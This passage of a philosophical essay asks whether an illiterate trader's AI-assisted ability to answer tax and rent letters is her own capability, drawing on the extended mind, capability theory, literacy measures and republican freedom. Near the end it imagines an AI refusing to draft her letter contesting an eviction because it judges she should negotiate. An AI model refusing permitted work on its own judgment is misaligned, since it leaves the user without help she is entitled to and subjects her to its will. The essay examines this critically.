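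Clark and Chalmers would argue that their explanation of Otto's behaviour is simpler because it leaves out the extra step about the notebook. This is persuasive for Otto, whose notebook changes only when he writes in it, but less so for Rosa. Suppose she answers her letters correctly for months, then starts misstating her income a week after the company replaces the model. Saying that she had forgotten how to do her taxes would be misleading. The more a tool changes independently of its user, the more useful it is for an explanation to mention the tool separately.

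We can also treat Rosa and the AI as one system without making the AI part of Rosa's mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with distributed cognition, which studies how people and artefacts share mental work and doesn't take the individual as the only unit. On this approach, the pair can answer nine kinds of letter. But Nussbaum rejected assessing a household in place of its members, and for the same reason an assessor who knows what the pair can do still has to ask what Rosa can do.

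### A tool that does its own reasoning

Otto's notebook contains only what he puts in it, whereas Rosa's AI interprets a letter, selects the relevant facts and words the reply, so it may seem more like a clerk than a memory. This objection is weaker for a calculator or the button in Tetris. They also do some of the work, but the user decides exactly which operation they carry out.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a smart tennis racket to explain why this matters for the conditions. The racket may feel like part of the player's arm, but it anticipates her movements and adjusts her strokes in ways she doesn't notice. A feeling of effortless control is good evidence that an ordinary racket is responding only to the player, but not that the smart racket is. Similarly, quick access and easy trust are weak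 evidence that the reasoning in a letter is Rosa's.

Clark and Chalmers might reply that a second agent can also be part of someone's mind. They saw no reason in principle why one partner in a very close couple could not hold some of the other's beliefs, and they suggested that a secretary, an accountant or a favourite waiter might do so too. In their view, this depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. But this reply makes the thesis less useful for sorting Rosa's abilities. If her AI can be part of her mind as an accountant can, then perhaps so can the neighbour who helps with her tax forms, and "internal" would cover much that most people regard as help.

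Others deny that the AI is an agent. Cuffari and colleagues argue that language models have no autonomy, because they depend on people to maintain them and have no norms of their own. The models' output has the structure of purposeful writing because they learned from people who had purposes. By contrast, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take seriously the idea that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and argue that the models satisfy key requirements of several theories of mental representation. If a model has beliefs, Rosa's letter may express the model's beliefs about her taxes.

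But the objection applies whether or not the AI has a mind, because the AI selects the arguments and the words, and Rosa doesn't know why it selected them. A defender can point out that brains also do a lot of unsupervised work. A speaker doesn't consciously choose each word and couldn't explain where it came from. Still, she understands the sentence as she says it and can stop if it is going wrong. Rosa can do this with an explanation in her own language, but much less well with a draft she can barely read.

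How someone uses an AI also makes a difference. Cuffari and colleagues cite Robert Clowes, who distinguishes three kinds of AI by how the user relates to them: assistant AI as a third party, companion AI as "you", and extension AI as part of herself. Rosa has an assistant in the version where the AI does the work for her, and something closer to a tutor in the version where it teaches her. Neither is a clear case of extension, even though the software could be the same in both.

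Conversation with an AI can still have a lasting effect on the person. Cuffari and colleagues argue that people take in a model's ways of using language as well as the skills that it makes possible. If Rosa hears "I request an extension of the deadline" in a dozen drafts, she may begin to say it at the counter herself. The phrase then belongs to her on any of these accounts, and she can still use it when the phone is off.

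### Between writing and being written for

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo propose *midtended* cognition, a term that combines "intended" and "extended", as an alternative to the categories "tool" and "partner", neither of which they think is right. In their opening example, a man at a conference can't find the word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and he accepts it and finishes his sentence. He already held the opinion, but his colleague supplied part of its expression. They define midtention as what happens when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional creation of something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result.

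They describe such cases along two dimensions. *Width* is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written and read. *Depth* is how finely the contributions of person and machine are interwoven. At the shallow end, person and machine exchange finished texts or whole paragraphs. Further down, they alternate word by word or letter by letter, and the deepest levels involve the body and eventually the brain. Exchanging complete pieces of work counts as conversation, and midtention begins where the exchange is finer.

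By this standard, Rosa is having a conversation when she sends a photograph and receives a complete reply, however much the AI knows about her. But she speaks the official language better than she reads it, so she could instead dictate her reply and let the AI offer a word whenever she got stuck. If she wanted to say that the office had the wrong figure and the AI suggested "disputed", she could recognise the word as the one she needed. That would be midtended cognition, and it is more plausibly Rosa's own ability than getting a finished reply is.

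The definition's weak point is the sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. Rosa might feel in each case that the letter was hers. Whether she could have noticed and rejected a bad suggestion would be a better indication of her capabilities.

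A user may also mistake the company's aims for her own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a winemaker paying for smart glasses to whisper the name of its wine when the wearer hesitates over an order. Similarly, if an AI recommended a paid tax adviser whenever Rosa paused over a form, she could find it hard to distinguish the recommendation from her own second thoughts.

Some later work counts AI as part of the person more readily. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI stops modelling its user's thinking and becomes part of it: the AI and the user adapt to each other, the AI performs a function equivalent to the user's own, and it is causally coupled to the user's thinking. The paper finds that the preconditions already exist in areas such as scheduling and communication. These criteria suit an assistant that has learned to arrange meetings as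 its user would. They suit Rosa's case less well, because she never fully had the reading skill that the AI supplies, so she has little ability of her own for the AI's function to match.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, want developers to treat AI as a component of the user's self. They think safety should come from the way person and AI regulate each other, rather than from outside control of the AI alone. They warn against "unstructured delegation", in which the AI takes over judgment while the person acquires no new role. They would leave goals and value judgments to the person and require the AI to justify its claims and signal uncertainty. These requirements are sensible, but someone who thinks of the AI as a second agent could accept all of them, because they also suit two parties who work together and check each other.

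### Keeping the tool under review

Oliveira is concerned that after a person and an AI become coupled, the AI may stop being reliable, trustworthy or accessible, and may also change what the person wants. Oliveira therefore adds a criterion of *maintainability*. For as long as the coupling lasts, the person must keep judging whether the AI still meets the other criteria, and must drop it if it doesn't. The AI must also remain subordinate to the person and have an off switch. Oliveira advises people to put off forming such coupled systems until they understand AI better.

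Rosa can turn off her phone, but it is harder for her to judge when she should, because she doesn't read well enough to notice if the translations get worse. She could find out from a fine, a rejected form, or a neighbour who occasionally checked a draft. She can therefore meet a modest standard of maintainability. To meet a strict one, she would have to verify the AI's work herself, which would take most of the reading skill that she uses the AI to replace.

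Maintainability also fits badly with the theory's central example. Because Otto has Alzheimer's disease, he might never notice if somebody altered his notebook. Inga can't check her memory from the outside either, although she sometimes finds out that it was wrong. If the criterion excludes Otto, it can't help explain why the notebook is part of his mind. It works better as advice about when to rely on a tool and who should be in charge of it.

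### A part of the mind that somebody else can change

Suppose that Rosa's AI meets every condition and is part of her mind. Twin Otto differs from Otto only in what is written in his notebook, and that is enough to give him a different belief. By the same reasoning, the company that makes Rosa's AI could change what she is able to understand by updating the model while she sleeps. Otto owns his notebook and normally nobody else writes in it, whereas Rosa rents the AI by the month and its maker can alter it or take it away.

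Clark and Chalmers suggested that, if their thesis is right, interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the thesis implies for a right to mental integrity. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies it to people who rely on generative AI to reason, and argues that restricting such a system may be better understood as intervening in their cognition. The paper adds that systematic disruption would need a proportionate justification even if the AI only supported the person's thinking from outside. Rosa might therefore have a serious complaint against a company that changed her AI without warning, whether or not the AI is part of her mind.

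But having grounds for complaint does not make the ability secure or put it under her control. A person with a pacemaker may depend on the manufacturer for its software, even though the device is inside her body. If the AI is part of Rosa, then her internal capabilities include some that she could lose because a card payment failed, and calling an ability internal would no longer imply that it goes wherever she goes.

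## The view that a real opportunity counts whoever supplies it

The first two views depend on whether the skill behind a reply is in Rosa or in a mind that extends to her phone. On the third view, Rosa has the capability if a suitable reply would go out if she decided to answer a letter, and nothing would go out if she decided not to. This holds even if her son or a machine does the reading.

Sen's formal account fits this view. He describes a person's *capability set* as all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, from which she chooses one. Suppose Rosa used to close her market stall for an afternoon whenever she needed a neighbour to read her a letter. She could earn a full day's income or answer the letter, but not both. With the AI she can do both, so her capability set has grown. The definition does not require the skill that makes a combination achievable to be her own.

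Supporters can also point out that hardly anyone produces their own opportunities. Most people couldn't grow their own food or set a broken bone, yet an assessor would normally say that someone with a shop and a hospital nearby can eat and get treatment.

However, the view doesn't count everything the AI sends. In the earlier example, if Rosa chose to dispute the tax bill but the AI's letter asked the office for instalments, she wouldn't have done what she chose to do. She has the capability to dispute the bill only if her choice reliably determines what the letter says.

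### External capabilities

In *External Capabilities*, the economists Foster and Handy (2008) developed the idea that people can have capabilities through one another. They thought the literature had concentrated on what people can do by themselves or with public services such as schools and clinics, and had neglected what they can do through friends and family. They define an *external capability* as an ability to function that a person has through a direct relationship with someone else who has the capability.

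In Foster and Handy's main example, a farmer uses an internet connection to follow crop prices at nearby markets, so he can bargain with middlemen or sell without them. He regularly passes the information on to a friend who farms next door. Both men can now get better prices, but the friend can do so only because of the friendship. Another example is a young child who can do almost nothing to stay healthy, but whose mother knows about hygiene and keeps track of what the local health centre offers. Foster and Handy also mention immigrants whose children learn the local language at school. Rosa is in a similar position if her son reads her post.

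They hold that external capabilities "ultimately reside in an individual's capability set". An assessor would therefore record the second farmer's access to crop prices as his own capability, not one he holds jointly with his friend. This meets Nussbaum's demand to assess each person separately, while allowing that one person's opportunities may depend on another. It also distinguishes external capabilities from those that people create by organising, for example in a union or a savings group, because the first farmer would know the prices even if he never shared them.

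The example of the child fits less well. Capabilities involve choice, and a baby doesn't choose to be healthy. It can't decline to be washed in the way that the second farmer can ignore the prices. Foster and Handy say that the people involved can decide whether to turn an external capability into a functioning, which here leaves the decision to the mother. If that were enough, Rosa would have the capability to answer her letters even if her son dealt with them all without telling her. The third view is more plausible if it requires the choice to be Rosa's.

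Foster and Handy concede that the quality of an external capability depends on the helper, who may also end the relationship or refuse to share. Help can tide someone over while she learns a skill, but it can also remove the pressure to learn it, and they leave open which effect is stronger. They note that repeated help sometimes teaches, as when a mother keeps her children healthy and shows them how to look after themselves later.

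They also suggest that people may be able to share skills such as literacy more easily than "higher order" capabilities such as reasoning. This fits the earlier distinction between tax letters and practical reason.

### Partial credit for living with a reader

Foster had earlier worked with the economist Kaushik Basu on a way to measure such help. The ordinary literacy rate is the share of adults who can read and write, and it treats all illiterate adults alike. *On measuring literacy* (Basu and Foster, 1998) divides them into two groups. *Proximate illiterates* live with at least one person who can read, and *isolated illiterates* do not. If an adviser leaves a brochure about a new crop variety, a proximate illiterate can ask someone at home to read it aloud.

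Basu and Foster's *effective literacy rate* gives partial credit for this. Chakravarty and Majumder (2005), in *Intersociety Literacy Comparisons*, write it as

B = A + αP

where A is the share of adults who are literate, P is the share who are proximate illiterates, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Isolated illiterates add nothing.

In an invented town, 40 per cent of adults can read, 35 per cent can't but live with someone who can, and 25 per cent have no reader at home. If α, the partial credit for living with a reader, is one quarter, effective literacy is 40 + ¼ × 35 = 48.75 per cent. Everyone who can't read then gets an AI that helps exactly as much as a reader at home. All of them, 60 per cent of adults, now get the partial credit, so effective literacy rises to 40 + ¼ × 60 = 55 per cent, although nobody has learned to read.

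The measure also depends on who lives with whom. Suppose there are two households of two adults each, and two of the four adults can read. If both readers live together, effective literacy is 50 per cent. If each household has one reader, each non-reader gets a quarter of a point and the figure is 62.5 per cent. Basu and Foster therefore expected the measure to encourage governments to spread literacy more evenly across households. An AI as good as a human reader and available to everybody would remove this incentive, because every household would have a reader.

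Basu and Foster showed that their measure is the only one that satisfies five conditions. One of these, *monotonicity*, requires the figure to rise whenever someone learns to read and nothing else changes. This rules out setting α at 1, because a woman who already had a reader at home would then add nothing to the figure by learning to read. The measure therefore combines two of the views in this debate by counting help from others, but always for less than the person's own skill.

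Under another axiom, *anonymity*, the only things that matter about people are whether they can read and which household they live in. A schoolboy who reads haltingly therefore counts for as much as a retired clerk. Mukherjee and Gupta (2003), in *Measures of Effective Literacy*, object to treating all helpers alike. They would let the credit depend on the reader's education, age and sex, and note that a relative who has moved away for work is less help than one who lives at home. In one version of their measure, a second reader who is less helpful than the first adds nothing. Under that rule, Rosa's AI would add to her credit only if it was more helpful than her son.

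Mukherjee and Gupta also complain that the value of α is arbitrary and can decide which of two regions ranks higher. Suppose a second town has 50 per cent literacy and no proximate illiterates, because its readers and non-readers live in separate households. The second town ranks above the first, by 50 to 48.75 per cent, when α is one quarter, but below it when α is one third, because the first town's figure rises to about 51.7 per cent.

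The measure also ignores help from outside the household. Chakravarty and Majumder observe that people from illiterate families in rural India usually ask a literate neighbour to help with things like bank withdrawal forms. Mitra (2015), in *On Literacy Rankings*, says that a broader definition of the household could include such helpers but would make it hard to tell where a household ends. This problem is smaller for AI than for neighbours because an AI is available in every household.

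### What fraction to use for an AI

Basu and Foster thought α should be estimated from data. Mitra cites research on farming methods in Guatemala and children's nutrition in Papua New Guinea as evidence that living with someone who can read brings benefits, sometimes large ones. *Is literacy shared within households?* (Basu, Narayan and Ravallion, 2001) found that illiterate adults in Bangladesh who lived with someone who could read earned significantly more outside farming than similar adults who did not. The difference was largest and most robust for women.

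But the higher earnings may have another cause. Basu and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups might differ in ways their data didn't record. In 2008 the economists Iversen and Palmer-Jones examined newer data from Bangladesh and similar data from India, and got somewhat different results. They suggested that illiterate women who marry into literate families may differ from other illiterate women in ways that affect their pay. A study of AI would have the same problem. If market traders with a chatbot earned more than those without one, they might have been more enterprising to begin with.

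With the AI, Rosa can deal with seven of the eight kinds of letter that she can't deal with alone, so her α is seven eighths. If α were the same for every non-reader in the invented town, effective literacy would be 40 + ⅞ × 60 = 92.5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when α is one quarter.

There are good reasons to set it higher for an AI than for a relative. Chakravarty and Majumder explain that the measure treats literacy within a household almost as a public good, so that helping one person leaves just as much help for the others. This is doubtful for a tired daughter with four relatives who can't read, but more realistic for software. Rosa can also take her phone to the market while her son is at school, and she may prefer to ask an AI about a medical letter that she doesn't want him to see.

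A relative can notice an unopened envelope, remember last year's dispute with the landlord, come along to the licensing office and check the AI's draft. The same AI may therefore be more useful to a person who lives with someone who can read than to a person who doesn't, although the isolated person needs it more. A single fraction for everybody would hide this difference.

The right fraction also depends on what the measure is for. Basu and Foster hoped that effective literacy would be better than the ordinary literacy rate at predicting outcomes such as how fast a new farming method spreads and how many children will learn to read. An AI might explain a crop brochure nearly as well as a relative could. But a child who watches her mother photograph letters for an AI to read may be less likely to learn to read than one who watches her mother read them. α could therefore be close to 1 for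 predicting the spread of a farming method and much lower for predicting the next generation's literacy.

The formula also implies that good help can weaken the case for teaching people to read. When someone who gets the partial credit learns to read, her contribution rises from α to 1, so the gain is three quarters if α is one quarter but only one eighth if α is seven eighths. The difference is larger for a household of four adults who can't read. If they have no help and α is one quarter, teaching one of them adds 1.75 points, one for her and a quarter for each of the other three. If all four already have an AI with an α of seven eighths, teaching one of them adds only an eighth of a point, because the others gain nothing from a second helper. A government that tried only to raise the figure would then have little reason to pay for evening classes.

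Basu and Lee (2008), in *A New and Easy-to-Use Measure of Literacy*, warned that measures of this kind usually give a higher figure than the ordinary literacy rate, which may make policymakers complacent. An AI increases that risk because it can raise the figure within weeks. Publishing A and P separately as well as the total is an easy precaution. Readers could then see that the share of adults in the invented town who could read was 40 per cent both before and after the AI arrived.

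### A helper or a tool

Foster and Handy's definition doesn't cover an AI as it stands, because it requires a relationship with another person who has the capability. An AI has the skill to answer tax letters, but it receives no tax letters and holds no licence that it could lose, so it has no opportunity of its own to share. A supporter of the third view can try to extend the definition, since the human relationship it requires can already be very distant. One of Foster and Handy's examples is Kiva, a website where people in rich countries lend money to small businesses in poor ones. They describe the borrower's access to credit as an external capability, although lender and borrower may never meet.

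But the supporter may not need to extend it. The first farmer gets his crop prices from an internet connection, and Foster and Handy call his capability individual, or perhaps socially created, but not external. Rosa gets her help from a device too, so in that respect she is like the first farmer and not like his friend. But he presumably reads the prices himself, while she relies on the device for the reading as well, so the AI is equipment that does what the friend next door did in Foster and Handy's example.

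The economist Jackson (2014), in *External capabilities and the limits to social policy*, finds Foster and Handy's categories awkward because only informal relationships count as external, although formal organisations are, if anything, further outside the person. He suggests a simpler distinction, in which people keep their internal capabilities when they move or change jobs but lose their external ones if the setting changes or disappears. By this definition, Rosa's ability to deal with the seven extra kinds of letter is external, whether a person or a machine helps her. Jackson adds that few capabilities, if any, are purely internal, since even literacy can be used only in a society that has writing.

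The philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken goes further and treats technology as part of what makes up a capability. Her 2013 thesis, *Taking a Capability Approach to Technology and Its Design*, starts from an account by Smith and Seward, in which a capability arises from a person's own capacities together with her position among other people. Oosterlaken adds technical objects as a third element. She draws on Clive Lawson's argument that such objects extend what people can do only as parts of larger networks. A car, for example, needs roads, petrol stations and driving schools.

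On this account, Rosa's capacities, the AI and the licensing office's procedures all help to make up the capability to answer letters. The capability is Rosa's because she is the one who can use it to keep her licence, so it is a mistake to ask whether she or the AI "really" has it. Oosterlaken uses "capacities" only for what Nussbaum calls basic and internal capabilities, so she can say that Rosa's capabilities have grown while her capacity to read has stayed the same.

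Oosterlaken also discusses a project in the Mbire district of Zimbabwe, where the charity Practical Action introduced mp3 players. People there began to call the player by a name that means "a machine with knowledge of cattle management". On the third view, a farmer who can now help a sick cow has gained a capability, even though the name places the knowledge in the machine. To help the cow, she must also be able to get to the player, follow the advice and obtain any medicine it recommends.

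Ratti and Graves (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. They argue that an AI expands a capability only for people who have the right conversion factors, the conditions for turning a resource into a functioning. Designers should therefore ask which of these conditions they are taking for granted. One of their examples is a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. Spending is a reasonable guide to illness only among people who can get care. The algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

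Rosa's AI makes reading skill a less important conversion factor, but it makes others more important. She needs a phone and a connection, and she has to explain her situation well enough for the AI to help. A trader who is too ashamed of her debts to describe them to a chatbot, or whose husband keeps the only phone, may have the app but not the capability. The third view counts opportunities that people really have, so an assessor can't infer them from download counts.

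The assessor must also consider how the AI affects people who don't have it. Oosterlaken quotes Lawson's warning that a technology may empower some people while making others powerless or redundant. If AI lets most traders reply to the tax office within a day, the office may shorten its deadlines or write longer letters. A trader without the AI who used to manage with a dictionary and two free evenings could then lose the capability to reply in time.

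### Surrogates for people who cannot choose alone

Nussbaum supports the third view most strongly in her discussion of cognitive disability. In *Creating Capabilities* she argues that a society should aim for people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them on their behalf. She adds that the surrogate may sometimes "supply part of the internal capability", for example by voting in place of someone who is unable to make a choice.

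She explains elsewhere what this might involve. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she favours flexible forms of guardianship and describes the Swedish system, in which a mentor can help a person without taking away her civil rights. In a 2009 article on the capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities, she distinguishes people who can form a political preference but need help to express it from people who can't form one. She argues that even people in the second group should have a vote, which a guardian would cast on their behalf. Otherwise, she thinks, a society would not be treating them as full and equal citizens.

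This is a large concession for a theorist who defines combined capabilities as including internal ones. If someone else may provide part of an internal capability, the person whose capability it is doesn't need to have every part herself. A supporter of the third view can argue that if a guardian's judgment can count towards a woman's capability to vote, an AI's reading can surely count towards Rosa's capability to pay her taxes. Rosa also contributes much more than the woman does, since Rosa decides what she wants and can object to what the AI proposes.

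But Nussbaum allows this only if the person can't develop enough ability to choose by herself. Rosa could learn to read better if she had time and a teacher. If surrogates were acceptable for everyone, a government could close its schools and appoint a reader for each citizen, which Nussbaum would reject. The passage therefore shows that a capability can include someone else's contribution, but not that this contribution would fulfill a government's duty to Rosa.

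An assessor can respect both points by counting Rosa as able to answer this month's tax demand while recording that she still has a claim to education. She has to deal with the demand before she could finish a literacy course, and what she can do about it now is a separate question from what her government ought to teach her. Foster and Handy similarly describe external capabilities as a possible interim solution while people build up their own.

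Surrogates also have duties. A guardian has to act in the interests of the person she represents, and a court can usually replace her if she doesn't. These duties matter most when the person can't object. The friend in Foster and Handy's example has no such duties, and he doesn't need them, because the second farmer can go to market and find out whether the prices were right. Rosa's case is between these, since she can check some of the AI's work but not all of it. The less she can check, the more the AI resembles a guardian, and the more reason there is to make somebody answerable for acting in her interests.

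### Independence as directing one's help

The independent living movement offers a different model, in which the person who receives help is in charge of it. Disabled activists in the United States built the movement from around 1970, partly in opposition to professionals who measured independence by how much people could do without assistance. Judith Heumann, one of its leaders, described independence as being able to make one's own decisions rather than doing things physically alone. Adolf Ratzka, who founded a Stockholm cooperative of people with personal assistants, has written that independent living means having the same choices and control in everyday life that non-disabled people take for granted, and that it doesn't rule out needing other people. In his model, disabled people choose their own assistants, train them and decide what they do and when.

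This suits Rosa better than surrogacy does, because it doesn't require her to be incapable of learning. The movement's supporters often compare a man who takes two hours to dress himself, and is then too tired to go out, with one who dresses in fifteen minutes with an assistant and goes to work. They regard the second man as more independent, even if he could dress himself. Rosa could spend Sunday working through a rent notice with a dictionary, but she might reasonably prefer to have the AI explain it in two minutes and spend the day with her son.

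The comparison is limited because the man can tell whether the assistant has buttoned his shirt properly, while Rosa may be unable to tell whether the AI has written the letter she asked for. Her position is closer to that of a blind man who employs a sighted person to read his post. He can't check the reading himself, but he can ask questions, have someone else reread an important letter and dismiss a reader who makes mistakes. Few people would deny that he runs his own affairs. Directing help therefore requires some way to find out when it has gone wrong and to change it, but not the ability to do the work or check all of it alone.

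By this standard, Rosa is directing the help she gets if she asks what a letter commits her to and sometimes has a neighbour read a draft. If she only presses "send", the AI is managing her affairs, and the nine kinds of letter that get answered are weaker evidence of what she can do.

Ratzka's demand for control also goes further than the third view requires. A disabled woman whose sister dresses her every morning has a real opportunity to get to work, and under the third view that opportunity counts. The movement's supporters would still want her to be able to hire an assistant, so that her job doesn't depend on staying on good terms with her sister.

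## The view that the person must control the supply

On the fourth view, an ability isn't fully a person's own while somebody else can withdraw it at will, even if they never do. Even if the sister hasn't missed a morning in ten years, she could stop tomorrow without giving a reason, so the woman she dresses may hesitate to criticise her.

Philip Pettit, a defender of Sen, argued for this view in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with her, or to withhold something from her, at will, whether or not anyone uses that power.

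### Living by someone's favour

Pettit takes from Sen the idea that a person is free in some matter when her preference decides what happens. She needn't do the choosing herself, but getting her way by luck isn't enough. Her preference also has to decide the outcome whatever she prefers. A prisoner who comes to like his cell gets what he wants, but he hasn't freed himself, because he still couldn't leave if he wanted to.

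Pettit thinks favour should be treated the same way. Suppose a master interferes in his servant's life until she learns to flatter him, after which she gets what she wants. If dependence on his goodwill did not affect her freedom, flattery would have made her free. Pettit finds this as hard to accept as the claim that a contented prisoner is free. He concludes that a person is free only if her preference decides the outcome without depending on anyone's goodwill.

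The comparison isn't exact. The prisoner's options stay the same when he comes to like his cell, but the servant can do more once her master leaves her alone. Pettit's better argument is that she gives up her standing as a person in exchange for the extra options. He makes it using the example of an imaginary country.

Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who spends his income on the poor, perhaps on a whim. The ruler provides generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises helicopter travel and flies the seriously ill to the best foreign hospitals. Nobody has to use any of it. Pettit agrees that the people are much better off and have good prospects of functioning well. But he denies that they have the corresponding capabilities, because everything depends on one man who has no obligation to continue. He also supposes that they could improve their prospects further by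 fawning on the ruler and his favourites, and he expects readers to find this repellent however well the people live.

A company that gave every market trader a free AI would be in much the same position as the ruler. Rosa would get nine kinds of letter answered, but on Pettit's argument she would have good prospects rather than capabilities for the seven kinds that need the AI. A monthly fee would change little if the company could close her account whenever it liked.

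### Sen's three cases

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) replied with three versions of the life of a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help.

| The woman's situation | Capability approach | Republican view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her, so she can't go out | Unfree | Unfree |
| Social security or volunteers always provide helpers, so she goes out when she likes | Free | Unfree |
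| She has well-paid servants who must obey her, so she goes out when she likes | Free | Free |

On the capability approach, the woman with helpers is as free as the woman with servants, because both can go out, but on the republican view she is as unfree as the woman whom nobody helps. Sen grants that the republican view captures a real difference between having helpers and having servants, which his own approach misses. But he objects that if having helpers and having no help are both simply unfreedom, then setting up social security does nothing for disabled people's freedom, which he considers a huge gap in a theory of justice.

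Sen wants to keep both ideas because he thinks freedom has several aspects, and he sees them as conflicting only if somebody insists on choosing one. Parents who can't found a school depend on public policy for their children's education, but a new school still makes the children freer to learn. Sen also mentions the Mughal emperor Akbar, who decreed that nobody should suffer interference on account of religion. Akbar had the same sort of power as Pettit's oil-rich ruler, since his subjects couldn't have stopped him from deciding otherwise, but Sen still accepts that the decree gave most of them effective freedom.

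Sen's example of the woman with helpers combines two kinds of help that Pettit can separate. Volunteers can stop coming, but if the law entitles her to a helper and she can take the local office to court, the officials aren't doing her a favour. Pettit explains that a democratic government may have to follow people's preferences because it fears their reaction, activists press their case, or its members would suffer from their own bad laws. A republican can therefore say that a secure entitlement makes the woman free, which leaves disagreement only about help that depends on goodwill.

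The economist and philosopher Mozaffar Qizilbash narrows the disagreement further in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. If the woman can't keep her self-respect while relying on volunteers, having servants gives her a capability for self-respect that volunteers don't. An assessor who counts self-respect among the functionings, as Nussbaum's list allows, can recognize this difference without republican theory. But a woman who felt comfortable relying on volunteers might lose nothing by this measure, while Pettit would still consider her dependent.

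### Getting the result and operating the controls

The demand for control can be confused with a demand that people do things themselves. *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985) distinguishes *effective power*, which a person has if things turn out as she would choose, from *control*, which she has if she operates the levers herself. *The Idea of Justice* illustrates this with an unconscious accident victim who has always rejected medicines derived from cruel experiments on animals. The doctor thinks such a medicine would be best for the victim but withholds it because he would have refused it, so the victim has effective power over his treatment but no control.

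Rosa has effective power when the AI reads a tax demand and sends the reply she wants, and Pettit doesn't require her to read it herself. He wrote his article to defend Sen against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had accused Sen of an "athletic" view of life in which people must achieve everything by their own activity. Pettit even accepts *virtual control*, where an arrangement runs without a person's attention but she would change it if it stopped giving her what she wanted. He returned to the idea in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009). Rosa could therefore leave her routine letters to an AI and still meet his standard, as long as she would find out about bad results and could then replace the AI.

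### Who could cut Rosa off

The company that runs the AI can close Rosa's account, raise the price or replace the model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users lost routines they had built around the old model, and others felt they had lost a companion. Many complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, but users had no right to the model.

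People with retinal implants from the American company Second Sight lost more. The implants used a camera in a pair of glasses and a small processor to give blind people a crude form of artificial vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the technology, which left more than 350 people with implants that they could no longer count on anyone to repair. But Second Sight had nearly gone out of business, so it didn't cut people off on a whim. The case points to a weakness in the republican view, because a company can fail its users just as completely even when it wants to keep its promises.

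Governments can withhold an AI too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security and didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality on that scale, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

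Most users probably lost little in those nineteen days. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos 5. Few people could have come to depend on either model, and Rosa wouldn't need the newest one to answer the tax office.

The case matters more for how the government used its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The government would have had less discretion if it had published its criteria and given reasons that a court could review, even if it had reached the same decision. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government reportedly finished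 a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but declined to make it public. The article considers the framework voluntary in name only.

If Rosa isn't American, the order targeted people like her. The pressures Pettit describes may keep a government attentive to its own citizens, but Rosa can't vote in American elections. She would have to hope that American users wanted the same thing she did.

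The AI may also refuse to help. Suppose Rosa wants to fight an eviction notice, but the AI won't draft the letter because it judges that she should negotiate. If it is following rules that the company trained into it, the company holds the power. If it is acting on aims nobody meant to give it, Rosa depends on something that neither she nor the company fully controls. Whether an AI can have a will, which domination seems to require, is as unsettled as whether it has beliefs. But in either case Rosa may start phrasing her requests to keep the AI willing, much as the people in Pettit's example humour their ruler.

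### How assistance can turn into domination

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to define mathematically when an AI assists someone. Let Q be the set of lives open to Rosa, and let v(b) list how well a life b does on each of her own goals. One life beats another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. M is the set of lives in Q that no other life in Q beats. One of their conditions for permissibly changing her options from Q to Q′ is that

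for every b in M, there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

After the change, she must still have an option at least as good as each of her best options before it. If she also gets an option better than one of them, the change assists her.

In the earlier example, Rosa had to choose between a full day's income and having a neighbour read her a letter, and neither option was better than the other. With the AI, she can have both the income and an answered letter, which is better than either option, so the AI assists her.

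Now suppose the company demands to see Rosa's messages with customers and will close her account if she refuses. London and Heidari give a similar example in which firms that control access to job openings demand more private information from job seekers. If her customers' privacy is one of Rosa's goals, she can now have only two of the following: a full income, an answered letter and privacy. She has fewer good options than she had before the demand, so the demand does not meet the condition. But compared with her life before the AI, she has lost nothing, because she can refuse and go back to the neighbour.

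London and Heidari compare a person's options just before and just after an interaction, so their baseline would be yesterday. This seems too strict if it means that a company may never withdraw a product that matters to someone. Their account of coercion gives companies more freedom, because a threat to make someone worse off is coercive only if the person making it has no independent right to do so, and companies normally have some right to change their terms. But they also point out that relying on an AI for something critical makes a person especially vulnerable to its faults, which is a reason to expect more from Rosa's supplier than from a shop that stops selling a brand of soap. This reason is stronger if her own reading has worsened since she began using the AI, because going back to the neighbour would then leave her worse off than when she started.

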